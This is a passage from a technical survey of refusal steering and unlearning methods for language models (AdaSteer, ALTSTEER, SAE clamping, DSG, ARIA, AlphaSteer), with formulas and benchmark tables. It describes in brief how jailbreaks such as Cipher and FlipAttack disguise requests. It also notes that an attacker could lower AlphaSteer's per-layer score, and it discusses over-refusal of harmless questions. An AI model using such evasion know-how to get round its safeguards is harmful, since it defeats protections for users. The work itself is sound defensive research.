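| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 → 11.1 | 28.1 → 9.0 | 70.5 → 61.5 | 37.9 → 34.9 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8 → 9.0 | 36.8 → 9.5 | 74.0 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 27.0 | 44.6 → 44.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9 → 7.6 | 37.1 → 12.6 | 79.0 → 55.5 | 37.7 → 32.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 |

The gate preserves answers to trivia questions almost perfectly and responses to open-ended instructions fairly well. Most of the loss is on borderline requests, which the models answered 9 to 23.5 percentage points less often. The loss would have been much larger without the gate, since Ministral answered only 2% of these requests with the refusal head always on. The false triggers that Han and colleagues show are familiar ones, such as a question about killing a mosquito and one about discrimination under Jim Crow. The harmful requests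 that the gate missed include one for an insult, made alongside two harmless tasks.

The reductions in harmful answers are somewhat suspect because the training requests came from the same benchmarks. The researchers trained the probes on Sorry-Bench and the refusal head on both Sorry-Bench and TrustLLM. When they trained the head without TrustLLM, the transfer was uneven. Llama's rate of harmful answers on TrustLLM still fell to 8.9%, but Qwen's fell only from 28.1% to 26.1% and Yi's from 36.8% to 34.3%.

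### AdaSteer: strength fitted to position

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, keep to vector addition but compute its strength from the prompt. They start with two differences of means, both taken at the last token of the prompt:

d_r = (mean of refused harmful prompts) − (mean of answered harmful prompts)

d_h = (mean of answered harmless prompts) − (mean of answered harmful prompts)

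Only refusal varies in the first contrast and only harmfulness in the second. They call d_r the rejection direction and d_h the harmfulness direction, although d_h points towards harmless prompts. A prompt's position along either direction is its distance from the answered harmful mean, m, and each strength is a straight-line function of a position:

α_r = w_r · ((h − m) · d_r) + b_r

α_c = w_c · ((h − m) · d_h) + b_c

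The strength α_r pushes towards refusal and α_c towards compliance. Both have upper and lower limits because extreme values garble the text. To fit the line for α_r, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model had answered, increased α_r until it refused, and recorded each prompt's position and the strength it needed. To fit the line for α_c, they took harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused and increased α_c until it answered. They needed only 5 to 15 answered harmful prompts per model to find the directions, but they then adjusted the lines by grid search on four jailbreaks and a set of borderline harmless prompts, which they did not use in the final test.

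On Llama 3.1 8B, w_r is −0.02 and b_r is −1.2, with limits of 0.08 and 0.22. Prompts from one attack set, AutoDAN, have an average position of −74.8 along d_r. The line gives 0.30, which the limit cuts to 0.22. Safe XSTest questions average −40.7, where the line gives −0.39 and the limit raises it to 0.08. AdaSteer therefore pushes even a harmless question slightly towards refusal, and relies on α_c to cancel the push. That strength averages 0.32 on XSTest and 0.03 on AutoDAN. (The published upper limit for α_c is 0.25, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

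There is a twist in how AdaSteer applies the second strength. It doesn't push along d_h. Instead, it uses the projection of d_h onto the rejection direction, which as written is

v_c = d_r (d_r · d_h)

The bracket is a single number, k, so v_c is a multiple of d_r, and the whole update reduces to

h′ = h + (α_r + k · α_c) d_r

AdaSteer takes each of its two readings at one chosen layer (layers 8 and 13 on Llama). It then steers at every layer, but only along that layer's d_r. A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one gets a smaller push towards refusal, or a net push away from it. If v_c fails to increase compliance, the researchers reverse its sign.

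Without the second reading, Llama answered 74% of borderline safe questions instead of 98%. The full results are again shown before and after steering. The first column covers seven jailbreak sets, and the second averages XSTest and OKTest, a similar set of sensitive-sounding questions.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 → 91.9 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
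| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 50.0 → 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 50.0 → 48.3 |

CAST resisted between 34% and 63% of the same attacks. The results on Qwen are harder to interpret than those on the other two models, because its harmfulness readings barely separate harmless prompts from attacks. Harmless test sets averaged between 37 and 43 along d_h, and attacks between 40 and 55. Zhao, Guo and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and credit the grid search for the good scores. If so, AdaSteer on Qwen depends less on the model's internal representation of harm than on tuning against prompts like those in the test.

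### ALTSTEER: a refusal followed by something useful

ALTSTEER is aimed at a different problem, the curt refusal that leaves a user with no explanation or alternative. Its refusal vector v_ref is the same contrast as AdaSteer's d_r, which Kwon and colleagues estimated from 2,500 sampled prompts. Its gating signal is the average cosine between the hidden state at the last template token and the refusal vector, over all L layers:

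s(h) = (1/L) · Σ cos(h, v_ref)

The gate opens when s is above zero. As with CAST, all prompts' hidden states share an offset, so there is no theoretical reason to set the threshold at zero. In practice, zero had the best F1 of five thresholds on both models tested. The gate opened on 77% of harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 81% on Qwen2.5 7B. About 39% of the test inputs were harmful. That share and the published precision imply that the gate also opened on roughly 2% of harmless inputs on Llama and below 1% on Qwen.

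A positive score means the model already leans towards refusing. ALTSTEER's gate therefore tends to stay shut when the model is about to answer a harmful request, which is the case SafeSwitch is designed to catch. Accordingly, steering hardly changed how often Llama refused. Across four sets of harmful requests, Llama refused between 75% and 96% without steering and between 74% and 96% with it. Because ALTSTEER mainly changes how the model refuses, its success is not evidence for the premise that a model represents a request as harmful even while complying with it.

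Once the gate opens, ALTSTEER adds two vectors at a single layer. The second, v_alt, is the difference between hidden states under an instruction to refuse with a reason and a safe alternative, and under an instruction to refuse in one short sentence. Kwon and colleagues remove the part of v_alt that lies along v_ref, so that the second vector doesn't add to the refusal. The strengths change with each generated token i, up to a maximum length T of 512:

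α_ref(i) = α_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T))

α_alt(i) = α_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T))

On Llama, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.13 by token 32 and 0.75 by token 128, while the other strength rises from 1.0 to 1.25 and then 1.5. The square root makes the change fastest at the start, so the refusal strength is the larger of the two for only the first sentence or so. The hidden states' alignment with v_ref turns negative at about token 25, around where the text moves from "I can't provide" to "However, I can provide information on". Reversing the schedule or holding both strengths constant produced fewer useful refusals.

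GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused the harmful request and whether it offered a constructive alternative, educational context or an explanation of the danger. A reply had to do both to count as a useful refusal. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Llama's rate of useful refusals rose from 13% to 79%. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 99% of the refusal labels and 91% of the alternative labels.

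The alternatives are not always safe. Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the replies that offered one for any detail that could help with the harmful goal. On Llama, ALTSTEER raised the share of these replies containing such detail from 8.6% to 18%. Because it also tripled the number of alternatives, the share of all harmful requests that received an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%, while the share that received a safe one rose from 22% to 61%. On Qwen, which already explained most of its refusals, the share that received a safe alternative slipped from 84% to 83%.

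Kwon and colleagues also ran SafeSwitch and AdaSteer on the same harmless tasks, scored here in percentages.

| Model | Method | Safe XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 93.6 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 74.6 |
| | SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 48.0 | 34.8 | 73.8 |
| | AdaSteer | 94.4 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| | ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 74.3 |
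| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 96.8 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 82.9 |
| | SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 | 82.1 |
| | AdaSteer | 90.4 | 48.4 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| | ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 51.1 | 48.0 | 83.2 |

A competitor ran these tests, but the results agree with the earlier papers where they overlap. SafeSwitch again refuses too many borderline questions and has little effect on most other tasks. It also raised refusal rates on sets of harmful requests that it wasn't trained on. For example, Llama's rate rose from 75% to 89% on BeaverTails, a broad collection of unsafe requests.

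AdaSteer's own paper did not test mathematics, so its collapse there on Qwen is a new finding. Qwen's harmfulness readings overlapped, and the grid search that compensated for this used jailbreaks and borderline questions, so nothing in the fitting kept the steering strength low on arithmetic problems. AdaSteer also reduced Qwen's refusals of plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench from 95% to 71%. Its harmfulness direction is computed entirely from prompts that the model answered. That data excludes harmful requests that the model would have refused without steering, and the push toward compliance may undo those refusals.

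## Sparse autoencoder features as triggers for clamping

CAST and the probe-based methods need labelled prompts to fit a detector for each purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. It learns these features from general text without labels, and each can serve as a ready-made detector. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as viral RNA, so a person can look up what would trigger clamping.

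### Encoding, clamping and the error term

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from the active features:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each feature i has a decoder direction dᵢ, a vector with the same dimension as the hidden state. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on active features. The reconstruction is never exact, and its error is e = h − ĥ.

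Clamping a feature means setting it to a fixed value c. A conditional rule has a trigger feature i, a threshold θ and a target feature j, which may be the same as i:

if zᵢ > θ, replace zⱼ by c, decode, and add e back

Since the decoder only sums its terms, everything except feature j cancels:

h′ = h + (c − zⱼ) dⱼ if zᵢ > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

This is the gated update with a hard gate and a push that depends on how active the target already is. Even when i and j are the same feature, detection uses its encoder vector and the push uses its decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) recommends decoder directions as the cleaner representation of a feature, since the encoder's weights may also reflect whatever helps to tell features apart.

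As an example, take a hidden state of two numbers and an SAE with three features: viruses, with direction (1, 0); cooking, with (0, 1); and refusal, with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder computes

z_virus = h₁ − 0.1

z_cooking = h₂ − 0.5

z_refusal = −0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂

and replaces negative results with zero. A token in a virology question has h = (2.0, 0.3), so only the virus feature is active, at 1.9. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0) and the error is (0.1, 0.3). If the rule sets the virus feature to −4 whenever it exceeds 0.05, the decoder now gives (−4, 0), and adding the error gives (−3.9, 0.3). The short formula agrees: 2.0 + (−4 − 1.9) = −3.9.

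A token in a soup recipe has h = (0.05, 2.5). The virus feature is zero, so the rule leaves h unchanged. Without the error term, the model would have received (0, 2.0) instead, even though the token did not trigger clamping.

Researchers use the word "clamping" for three designs, which treat these two tokens differently:

| Design | Virology token (2.0, 0.3) | Soup token (0.05, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
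| Set the virus feature to −4 on every token | (−3.9, 0.3) | (−3.95, 2.5) |
| Set the virus feature to −4 only where it exceeds 0.05 | (−3.9, 0.3) | unchanged |
| Where the virus feature exceeds 0.05, set the refusal feature to 5 | (−1.0, −3.7) | unchanged |

Clamping a feature on every token is a form of always-on steering because it has no gate. Clamping a feature only where it is active suits removing a subject, because the subject's feature shows where to act. It is less suited to refusal, since the refusal feature may be inactive when a model is about to comply with a harmful request. Using one feature to trigger a different intervention, which need not be a clamp, avoids that problem, much as CAST pairs a condition vector with a refusal vector.

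### A refusal feature clamped on every token

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known refusal experiment, mostly without a gate, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 and tested it on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many worded to mislead a model. Feature 22373 increased refusals of harmful prompts the most.

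The table gives percentages on the full tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25.

| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
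| Feature 22373 at 12, unsafe prompts only | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model refused none of the benchmark questions but answered more of them incorrectly, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Passing the hidden states through the SAE without clamping anything lowered the MMLU score by only about two points, so most of the drop came from the clamping. Clamping a philosophy feature also lowered the benchmark scores, so the effect was not specific to the refusal feature. It also led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

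The side effects were partly due to the choice of feature. Clamping feature 20528 led the model to refuse fewer harmful prompts than clamping the other feature did, but it also led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts and preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability. The side effects also depended on the clamp value. With both features clamped at only 4, the success rate of attacks that append an optimised suffix fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by three points and its GSM8K score did not fall.

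For the last row of the table, the researchers applied the clamp only when a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier labelled the prompt unsafe. This removed nearly all the damage and kept most of the extra refusals. WildGuard's makers also built the classifier, so these were prompts of a kind it was built to classify. The GSM8K score rose by two points even though prompts labelled safe bypassed the SAE, which suggests differences of that size are noise.

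They also tried using the refusal feature as its own gate by multiplying its value instead of fixing it, so that an inactive feature would stay near zero. With a factor of 100, MMLU hardly changed, but refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 22% to 33%. With a factor of 500, these refusals reached 74% and MMLU fell to 1.8%, well below chance, so the model can rarely have given a valid answer. The encoder evidently assigns the refusal feature a small nonzero value on ordinary exam questions, and multiplying that value by a large enough factor steers the model strongly.

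### Removing hazardous knowledge

Most conditional clamping aims at unlearning, or making a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The usual baseline is RMU, which retrains a model so that its hidden states become random on hazardous text.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) clamped biology features in two small Gemma models wherever those features were active. Setting the features to zero had little effect, and only negative values worked. This is probably because zeroing a feature removes one term of the reconstruction, while other features and the reconstruction error still carry related information. When they clamped several features to cover several topics, the side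 effects were at least as large as RMU's.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE with about 16,000 features. They discarded features whose activation frequency in safe biology texts exceeded a very low threshold, then ranked the rest by their frequency in hazardous biology texts. Clamp Prime sets the top five features to −300 where they are active. Refusal Clamp uses the top ten only as triggers. If any of them exceeds 0.05 on a token, the method sets a separate refusal feature to −500.

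They describe Clamp Prime as having a slightly raised threshold, but their published settings for the best model clamp any value above zero. With those settings, Clamp Prime is very close to the method of Farrell and colleagues.

The negative sign in Refusal Clamp is odd, because it pushes the hidden state away from refusal. When the researchers attacked the steered model with an optimised suffix, it produced gibberish instead of declining. The clamp therefore probably works by disrupting the model's computation on the triggered tokens, in which case the choice of trigger matters more than the choice of feature to clamp.

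Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, moved the decision from the single token to the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), scores each feature by its average squared activation. It keeps the features whose score on hazardous text is highest relative to their score on ordinary text, typically the top 5%, and from these takes the 10 to 20 most active on hazardous text. The firing rule then counts tokens:

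ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens in x)

The gate opens when ρ exceeds a threshold τ, set at the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia text, so about 5% of that text would trigger it. Once the gate opens, DSG sets every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. For example, if τ were 0.2, a 40-token question with chosen features active on 14 tokens would have ρ = 0.35, and DSG would clamp the features on all 40.

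Muhamed and colleagues prove that no other test has fewer misses than DSG's at the same rate of false triggers, if the odds of a text being hazardous depend only on ρ and never fall as ρ rises. This is a strong condition, since a single rare term can make a question hazardous without raising ρ much. A long document can also keep DSG from detecting a short hazardous request, as it can with CAST.

The two teams tested their methods on different sets of questions. Khoriaty and colleagues used all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the 522 that their model, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, so its accuracy before modification is 100%. The last two columns rescale both sets of scores so that guessing is 0 and the unmodified model is 100.

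| Tested by | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Hazardous knowledge left | General knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | RMU | 58.6 → 31.5 | 57.1 → 58.3 | 19 | 100 |
| | Clamp Prime | 58.6 → 29.9 | 57.1 → 55.2 | 14 | 93 |
| | Refusal Clamp | 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 | 6 | 88 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | RMU | 100 → 50.0 | 100 → 99.5 | 33 | 99 |
| | Farrell's method | 100 → 59.2 | 100 → 99.0 | 46 | 99 |
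| | DSG | 100 → 29.6 | 100 → 99.3 | 6 | 99 |

Refusal Clamp and DSG leave about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, but DSG does far less harm to other knowledge, losing only two of 305 questions on MMLU. Its gate over the whole input seems to be responsible, because clamping the same features wherever they were active lowered MMLU scores when the clamp was strong. RMU did much better when Khoriaty and colleagues tested it, so its tuning or the choice of questions may explain part of DSG's lead.

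The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, most of which have little to do with virology. MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, is a harder test of the gate because the model has to forget some BBC articles and remember others. With DSG, the score for knowledge to be forgotten fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for knowledge to be kept fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. Word-for-word recall of the articles to be forgotten fell by less, from 21.2 to 11.8. These results are surprisingly good, because if the SAE features activated similarly on both sets of articles, a threshold that spares 90% of the retained articles would also spare 90% of the others. The features must therefore distinguish the two sets, but it isn't obvious how.

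### A detector without a clamp

ARIA, the method in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), uses SAE features only for detection. Instead of clamping them, it replaces the model's reply with "I don't know" when the detector triggers. As the model generates text, ARIA records three numbers for each feature in the chosen layers: the share of tokens on which it has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier, trained with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, combines these numbers. The researchers choose its threshold to meet a target rate of false triggers on text the model should still handle.

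On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the accuracy of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters fell from about 32% to 0%. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because both models started only seven or eight points above the 25% that a model with no knowledge would score by guessing, and "I don't know" always counts as wrong. The result does show that the gate opened on every question the models would have got right.

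MMLU fell from 36.0% to 35.5% on the distilled DeepSeek model and from 35.9% to 34.5% on Gemma 3 1B. If false triggers explain the whole loss, the gate wrongly opened on about 1.4% and 3.8%, respectively, of the questions these models would have answered correctly.

The gate did worse on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, a tenth of whom the model should forget. On Gemma, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell only from 37.1% to 28.6% for the forgotten authors. "I don't know" shares almost no words with a correct answer, so the gate must have stayed shut, or opened too late, on roughly three quarters of these questions. But ARIA scored above 97% on forgetting with the DeepSeek model on a version of TOFU for reasoning models, so success on one subject and model is weak evidence of success on another.

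### What a readable trigger is worth

SAE features can be chosen by their descriptions instead of with training data. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia, a public site with machine-written descriptions of SAE features, for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", and used the 20 most relevant features for each. This version of DSG beat both RMU and the method of Farrell and colleagues without using any examples of hazardous text. The researchers could not get the threshold τ from the descriptions, so they tried a range of values and found that 60% worked best for biology and 20% for cybersecurity.

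Readable features also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Li and colleagues traced several of ARIA's false triggers on harmless questions to features that respond to the style of an answer. One responds to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples of hazardous answers but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A probe on the raw hidden state could learn the same shortcut, but its weights would be much harder to interpret.

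The ten triggers of Refusal Clamp also suggest where it could misfire before anyone runs a test. Most concern viruses and the spread of disease. Others respond to cybersecurity threats, mental health during the pandemic, and safety rules for public spaces. A question about masks in shops could plausibly set off a method meant for bioweapons, and testing on MMLU history or geography questions would not reveal this problem.

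*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a feature's label may describe when the feature is active but not what clamping it does, and that neighbouring features can compensate for the change. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that activation statistics are a poor basis for choosing features to steer. Both warnings apply more to clamped features than to triggers, because a trigger only has to be active in the right places. But labels tend to reflect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they may not hold for the weak activations that also pass a threshold as low as 0.05.

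Feature splitting causes more trouble for triggers, because an SAE often spreads one concept over many features and a single trigger misses whatever the others cover. O'Brien and colleagues found at least two features that strongly increase refusal, and Khoriaty and colleagues needed several features for viruses alone. Opening the gate when any feature on a list is active reduces these misses but, like CAST's OR rules, adds false triggers. DSG limits false triggers by requiring activity on a large enough share of the tokens. ARIA weighs many features together, which makes its trigger somewhat harder to interpret.

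Later papers differ in how they use SAE features. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds its steering vector from the features that differ most between target and neutral text, and defines a separate probe to measure the behaviour. *SteerAct* (2026), which steers models that control robots, uses a single feature both to monitor the model and to steer it. It picks the feature whose activity over time best separates successful attempts from failed ones, then compares that feature's history with past attempts to decide when and how to steer it.

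Training an SAE also takes a lot of compute if nobody has published one for the model. The one for Phi-3 Mini took about a week on a single A100 GPU, while a linear probe takes almost no compute to train. The main tests of DSG and ARIA compared them with weight edits and, for DSG, another SAE method, so they don't show whether SAE features detect hazardous text better than a probe on the same hidden states.

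## A learned map that is close to zero on harmless prompts: AlphaSteer

Most of the gates described so far open when a score passes a threshold. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, has no threshold. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Δ and adds the result, scaled by the strength α:

s = Δh

h′ = h + αs

The researchers build Δ so that s is close to zero on harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector v on harmful ones. Each steered layer has its own Δ, which they compute from hidden states at the last token of example prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, each Δ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

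### Directions that harmless prompts do not use

Write the harmless hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix B. The map leaves all of them unchanged if

ΔB = 0

Each row of Δ must then be perpendicular to every harmless hidden state in the sample. The vectors with this property form the null space of B (strictly, its left null space).

B has nearly 15,000 columns, one per prompt, so it is easier to work with C = BBᵀ, which has only 4,096 and has the same null space. To see why, suppose Cx = 0. Then

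0 = xᵀCx = xᵀBBᵀx = |Bᵀx|²

A vector of length zero has only zero entries, so x is perpendicular to every column of B. Conversely, if Bᵀx = 0, then Cx = B(Bᵀx) = 0.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of C, a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … of length one that C stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the factor by which C stretches each one, and here it has a simple meaning:

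eigenvalue of uᵢ = sum of (uᵢ · b)² over all harmless hidden states b

It is large for directions that harmless prompts use heavily and zero for directions they never use. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space. If they are the columns of a matrix U₀, the projection

P = U₀U₀ᵀ

keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Pb is then zero for every harmless b in the sample, and any map of the form Δ = WP gives Δb = W(Pb) = 0, whatever W is.

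Sheng and colleagues call C a covariance matrix, but they do not subtract the mean first. This is useful because the shared offset that made CAST's scores hard to interpret is then one of the directions in which activations on harmless prompts are largest, so P largely removes it.

### Sending harmful prompts to the refusal vector

The matrix W is still free, and the researchers choose it by regularised least squares. Let M hold the harmful hidden states as columns, and let V hold the same number of copies of v. The fit minimises

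|WPM − V|² + β|WP|²

where the bars mean the sum of all squared entries. The first term measures how far each harmful prompt's added vector is from v. The second penalises large entries in the map, which limits overfitting, and the researchers generally set β to 10. The minimum has an exact formula:

W = V Mᵀ P (P M Mᵀ P + βP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here inverts the matrix within the null space and gives zero outside it.

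The result simplifies because every column of V is the same vector. Taking v out as a factor gives

Δh = (w · h) v

w = (P M Mᵀ P + βP)⁺ P m

where m is the sum of the harmful hidden states. The map therefore always pushes along v, and the prompt determines only how far. Canesse and colleagues describe AlphaSteer as having no explicit gate, but w · h does the job of g(h) in the gated update. Unlike a gate, it has no limits at 0 and 1. A hidden state that scores 2 receives twice the refusal vector, and one with a negative score receives a push away from refusal.

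With this simplification, a program could store just v and w for each layer, a total of 8,192 numbers per layer, instead of the 16.8 million entries of Δ.

### The map in two dimensions

The earlier toy model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3, and v = (3, 0). If the harmless sample is (1, 0) and (2, 0), C has 5 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 5, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0, so P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. With one harmful example at (1, 1) and β = 0, the formula gives w = (0, 1). The table shows the results at α = 1.

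| Prompt | h | Score w · h | Added vector | Steered h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the sample | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0), answered |
| Harmful, in the sample | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 0) | (4, 1), refused |
| Harmless, new | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0) | (1.6, 0.2), answered |
| Harmful, new | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 0.5), answered |

The new harmless prompt receives a fifth of the refusal vector because part of its hidden state lies in a direction absent from the harmless prompts in the sample. The proof that Δb = 0 covers only the sampled hidden states and combinations of them. The new harmful prompt receives only half the vector, so the model still answers it. At α = 2 the model refuses the harmful prompt, but when α is above about 3.3 the model also refuses the new harmless prompt.

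The activations of real harmless prompts have at least a small component in every direction. If the harmless sample were (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) instead, the eigenvalues would be 2 and 0.02. Neither is zero, so the only map that satisfies ΔB = 0 exactly is Δ = 0, which steers no prompt at all. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of them, as zero. In the toy case, treating 0.02 as zero restores the old P and the old map, but the prompt at (1, 0.1) then receives a tenth of the refusal vector even though it is in the harmless sample.

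### How much the harmless sample covers

The harmless sample contains 10,000 Alpaca instructions, 4,000 prompts from Coconot, a data set about when a model should decline, and 900 mathematics problems. To check whether it covers other harmless prompts, the researchers measured

coverage(h) = |h − Ph|² / |h|²

Coverage is the share of a hidden state's squared length that lies in the protected directions. On harmless test prompts, Llama's coverage was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. Coverage this high can still allow a harmful push, as it does for the toy prompt at (1, 0.2), which has a coverage of 0.96. In a real model, the same coverage usually allows less harm because the uncovered part spreads over about 2,460 directions and only its component along w affects the push.

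When the map is learned from too few harmless prompts, it behaves much more like an always-on vector, and ordinary performance drops. Sheng and colleagues measure ordinary performance with a utility score, the average of the results on XSTest, AlpacaEval, MATH500 and GSM8K. Llama scored 67.1 without steering and 67.3 with AlphaSteer. The score fell to 52.9 with only 3,000 harmless prompts, and it fell further with 1,000, while the model resisted 99.7% of attacks.

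The run with 1,000 prompts also illustrates that the guarantee doesn't cover new prompts. A thousand hidden states can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero, more than the 60% that the method needs. If the researchers kept the 60% setting, the map was exactly zero on every harmless prompt in the sample, but it still did the most damage to new ones.

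Leaving out the mathematics problems did less harm than using a small sample. The average coverage of mathematical prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91 out of 100, and no other mathematics score on the three models changed by more than two questions. Ordinary instructions evidently cover most of the directions found in mathematical prompts.

The researchers also varied the share of eigenvalues that they treated as zero on Llama. All the other figures are percentages.

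| Eigenvalues treated as zero | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8 | 92.8 | 50.9 | 45 | 81 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 49.9 | 47 | 80 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 42 | 78 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 23 | 33 |

At 10%, the map can use only the roughly 410 directions in which harmless prompts have the smallest activations, yet it raises resistance to attacks from 48% to 82%. Much of what distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts must therefore lie in these directions. The losses become serious only when the map can use nearly all directions.

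### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

The main test used the same seven attack families and the same ordinary tasks as the always-on experiment described earlier. The figures again show results before and after steering.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH500 | GSM8K | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 → 91.9 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 45 → 46 | 81 → 84 | 67.1 → 67.3 |
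| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 67 → 65 | 96 → 95 | 77.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 24.7 → 98.2 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 50.0 → 48.5 | 44 → 43 | 79 → 79 | 63.8 → 62.4 |

(Llama's scores for the seven families actually average 49.4 and 92.7, so the published averages are slightly off.)

AlphaSteer resisted nearly as many attacks as the always-on vector and avoided nearly all of the damage that vector caused. It also did better than fine-tuning. Llama fine-tuned to refuse, using the same amount of data, resisted 68.6% of attacks, and its utility score fell to 56.9. Fitting AlphaSteer took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning.

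The weakest result was on Cipher, an attack that hides the request in code, where the steered Llama resisted 63% of attempts. The figure depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o scored the unsteered Llama at 0% on Cipher, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored it at 100%. Sheng and colleagues say Llama Guard wrongly accepts replies that comply. With Llama Guard as the judge, steering raises Llama's average across attacks from 71.0% to 99.3%, a large gain but smaller than with GPT-4o as the judge.

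The researchers kept the seven attack families out of the 2,000 harmful training prompts, half of which came from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of other jailbreaks. The questions inside the attacks are less independent of the training data. All 100 came from AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the other 420 were used for training. The paper describes removing near-duplicates, but this step seems to have removed none of those 420.

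AlphaSteer's success against an attack can also depend on small changes in the steering strength α. FlipAttack disguises a request by flipping characters or words. At α = 0.4, Llama resisted 2% of one variant and none of another. At the default of 0.5, it resisted 99% and 84%, respectively. These attacks presumably have low scores on w, so they need a larger α, and an attack with slightly lower scores could succeed at the default.

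Sheng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the steered model. After 200 steps of searching for a suffix that makes the model comply, the attacker failed on 95.5% of requests, compared with 79.5% for the always-on vector and 57.5% without steering. They attribute this to the more complex geometry of steering that depends on the input. But since Δh = (w · h) v, an attacker has only one score, w · h, to lower at each steered layer. A search that targeted those scores directly would be a harder test.

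### Whether d² parameters overfit

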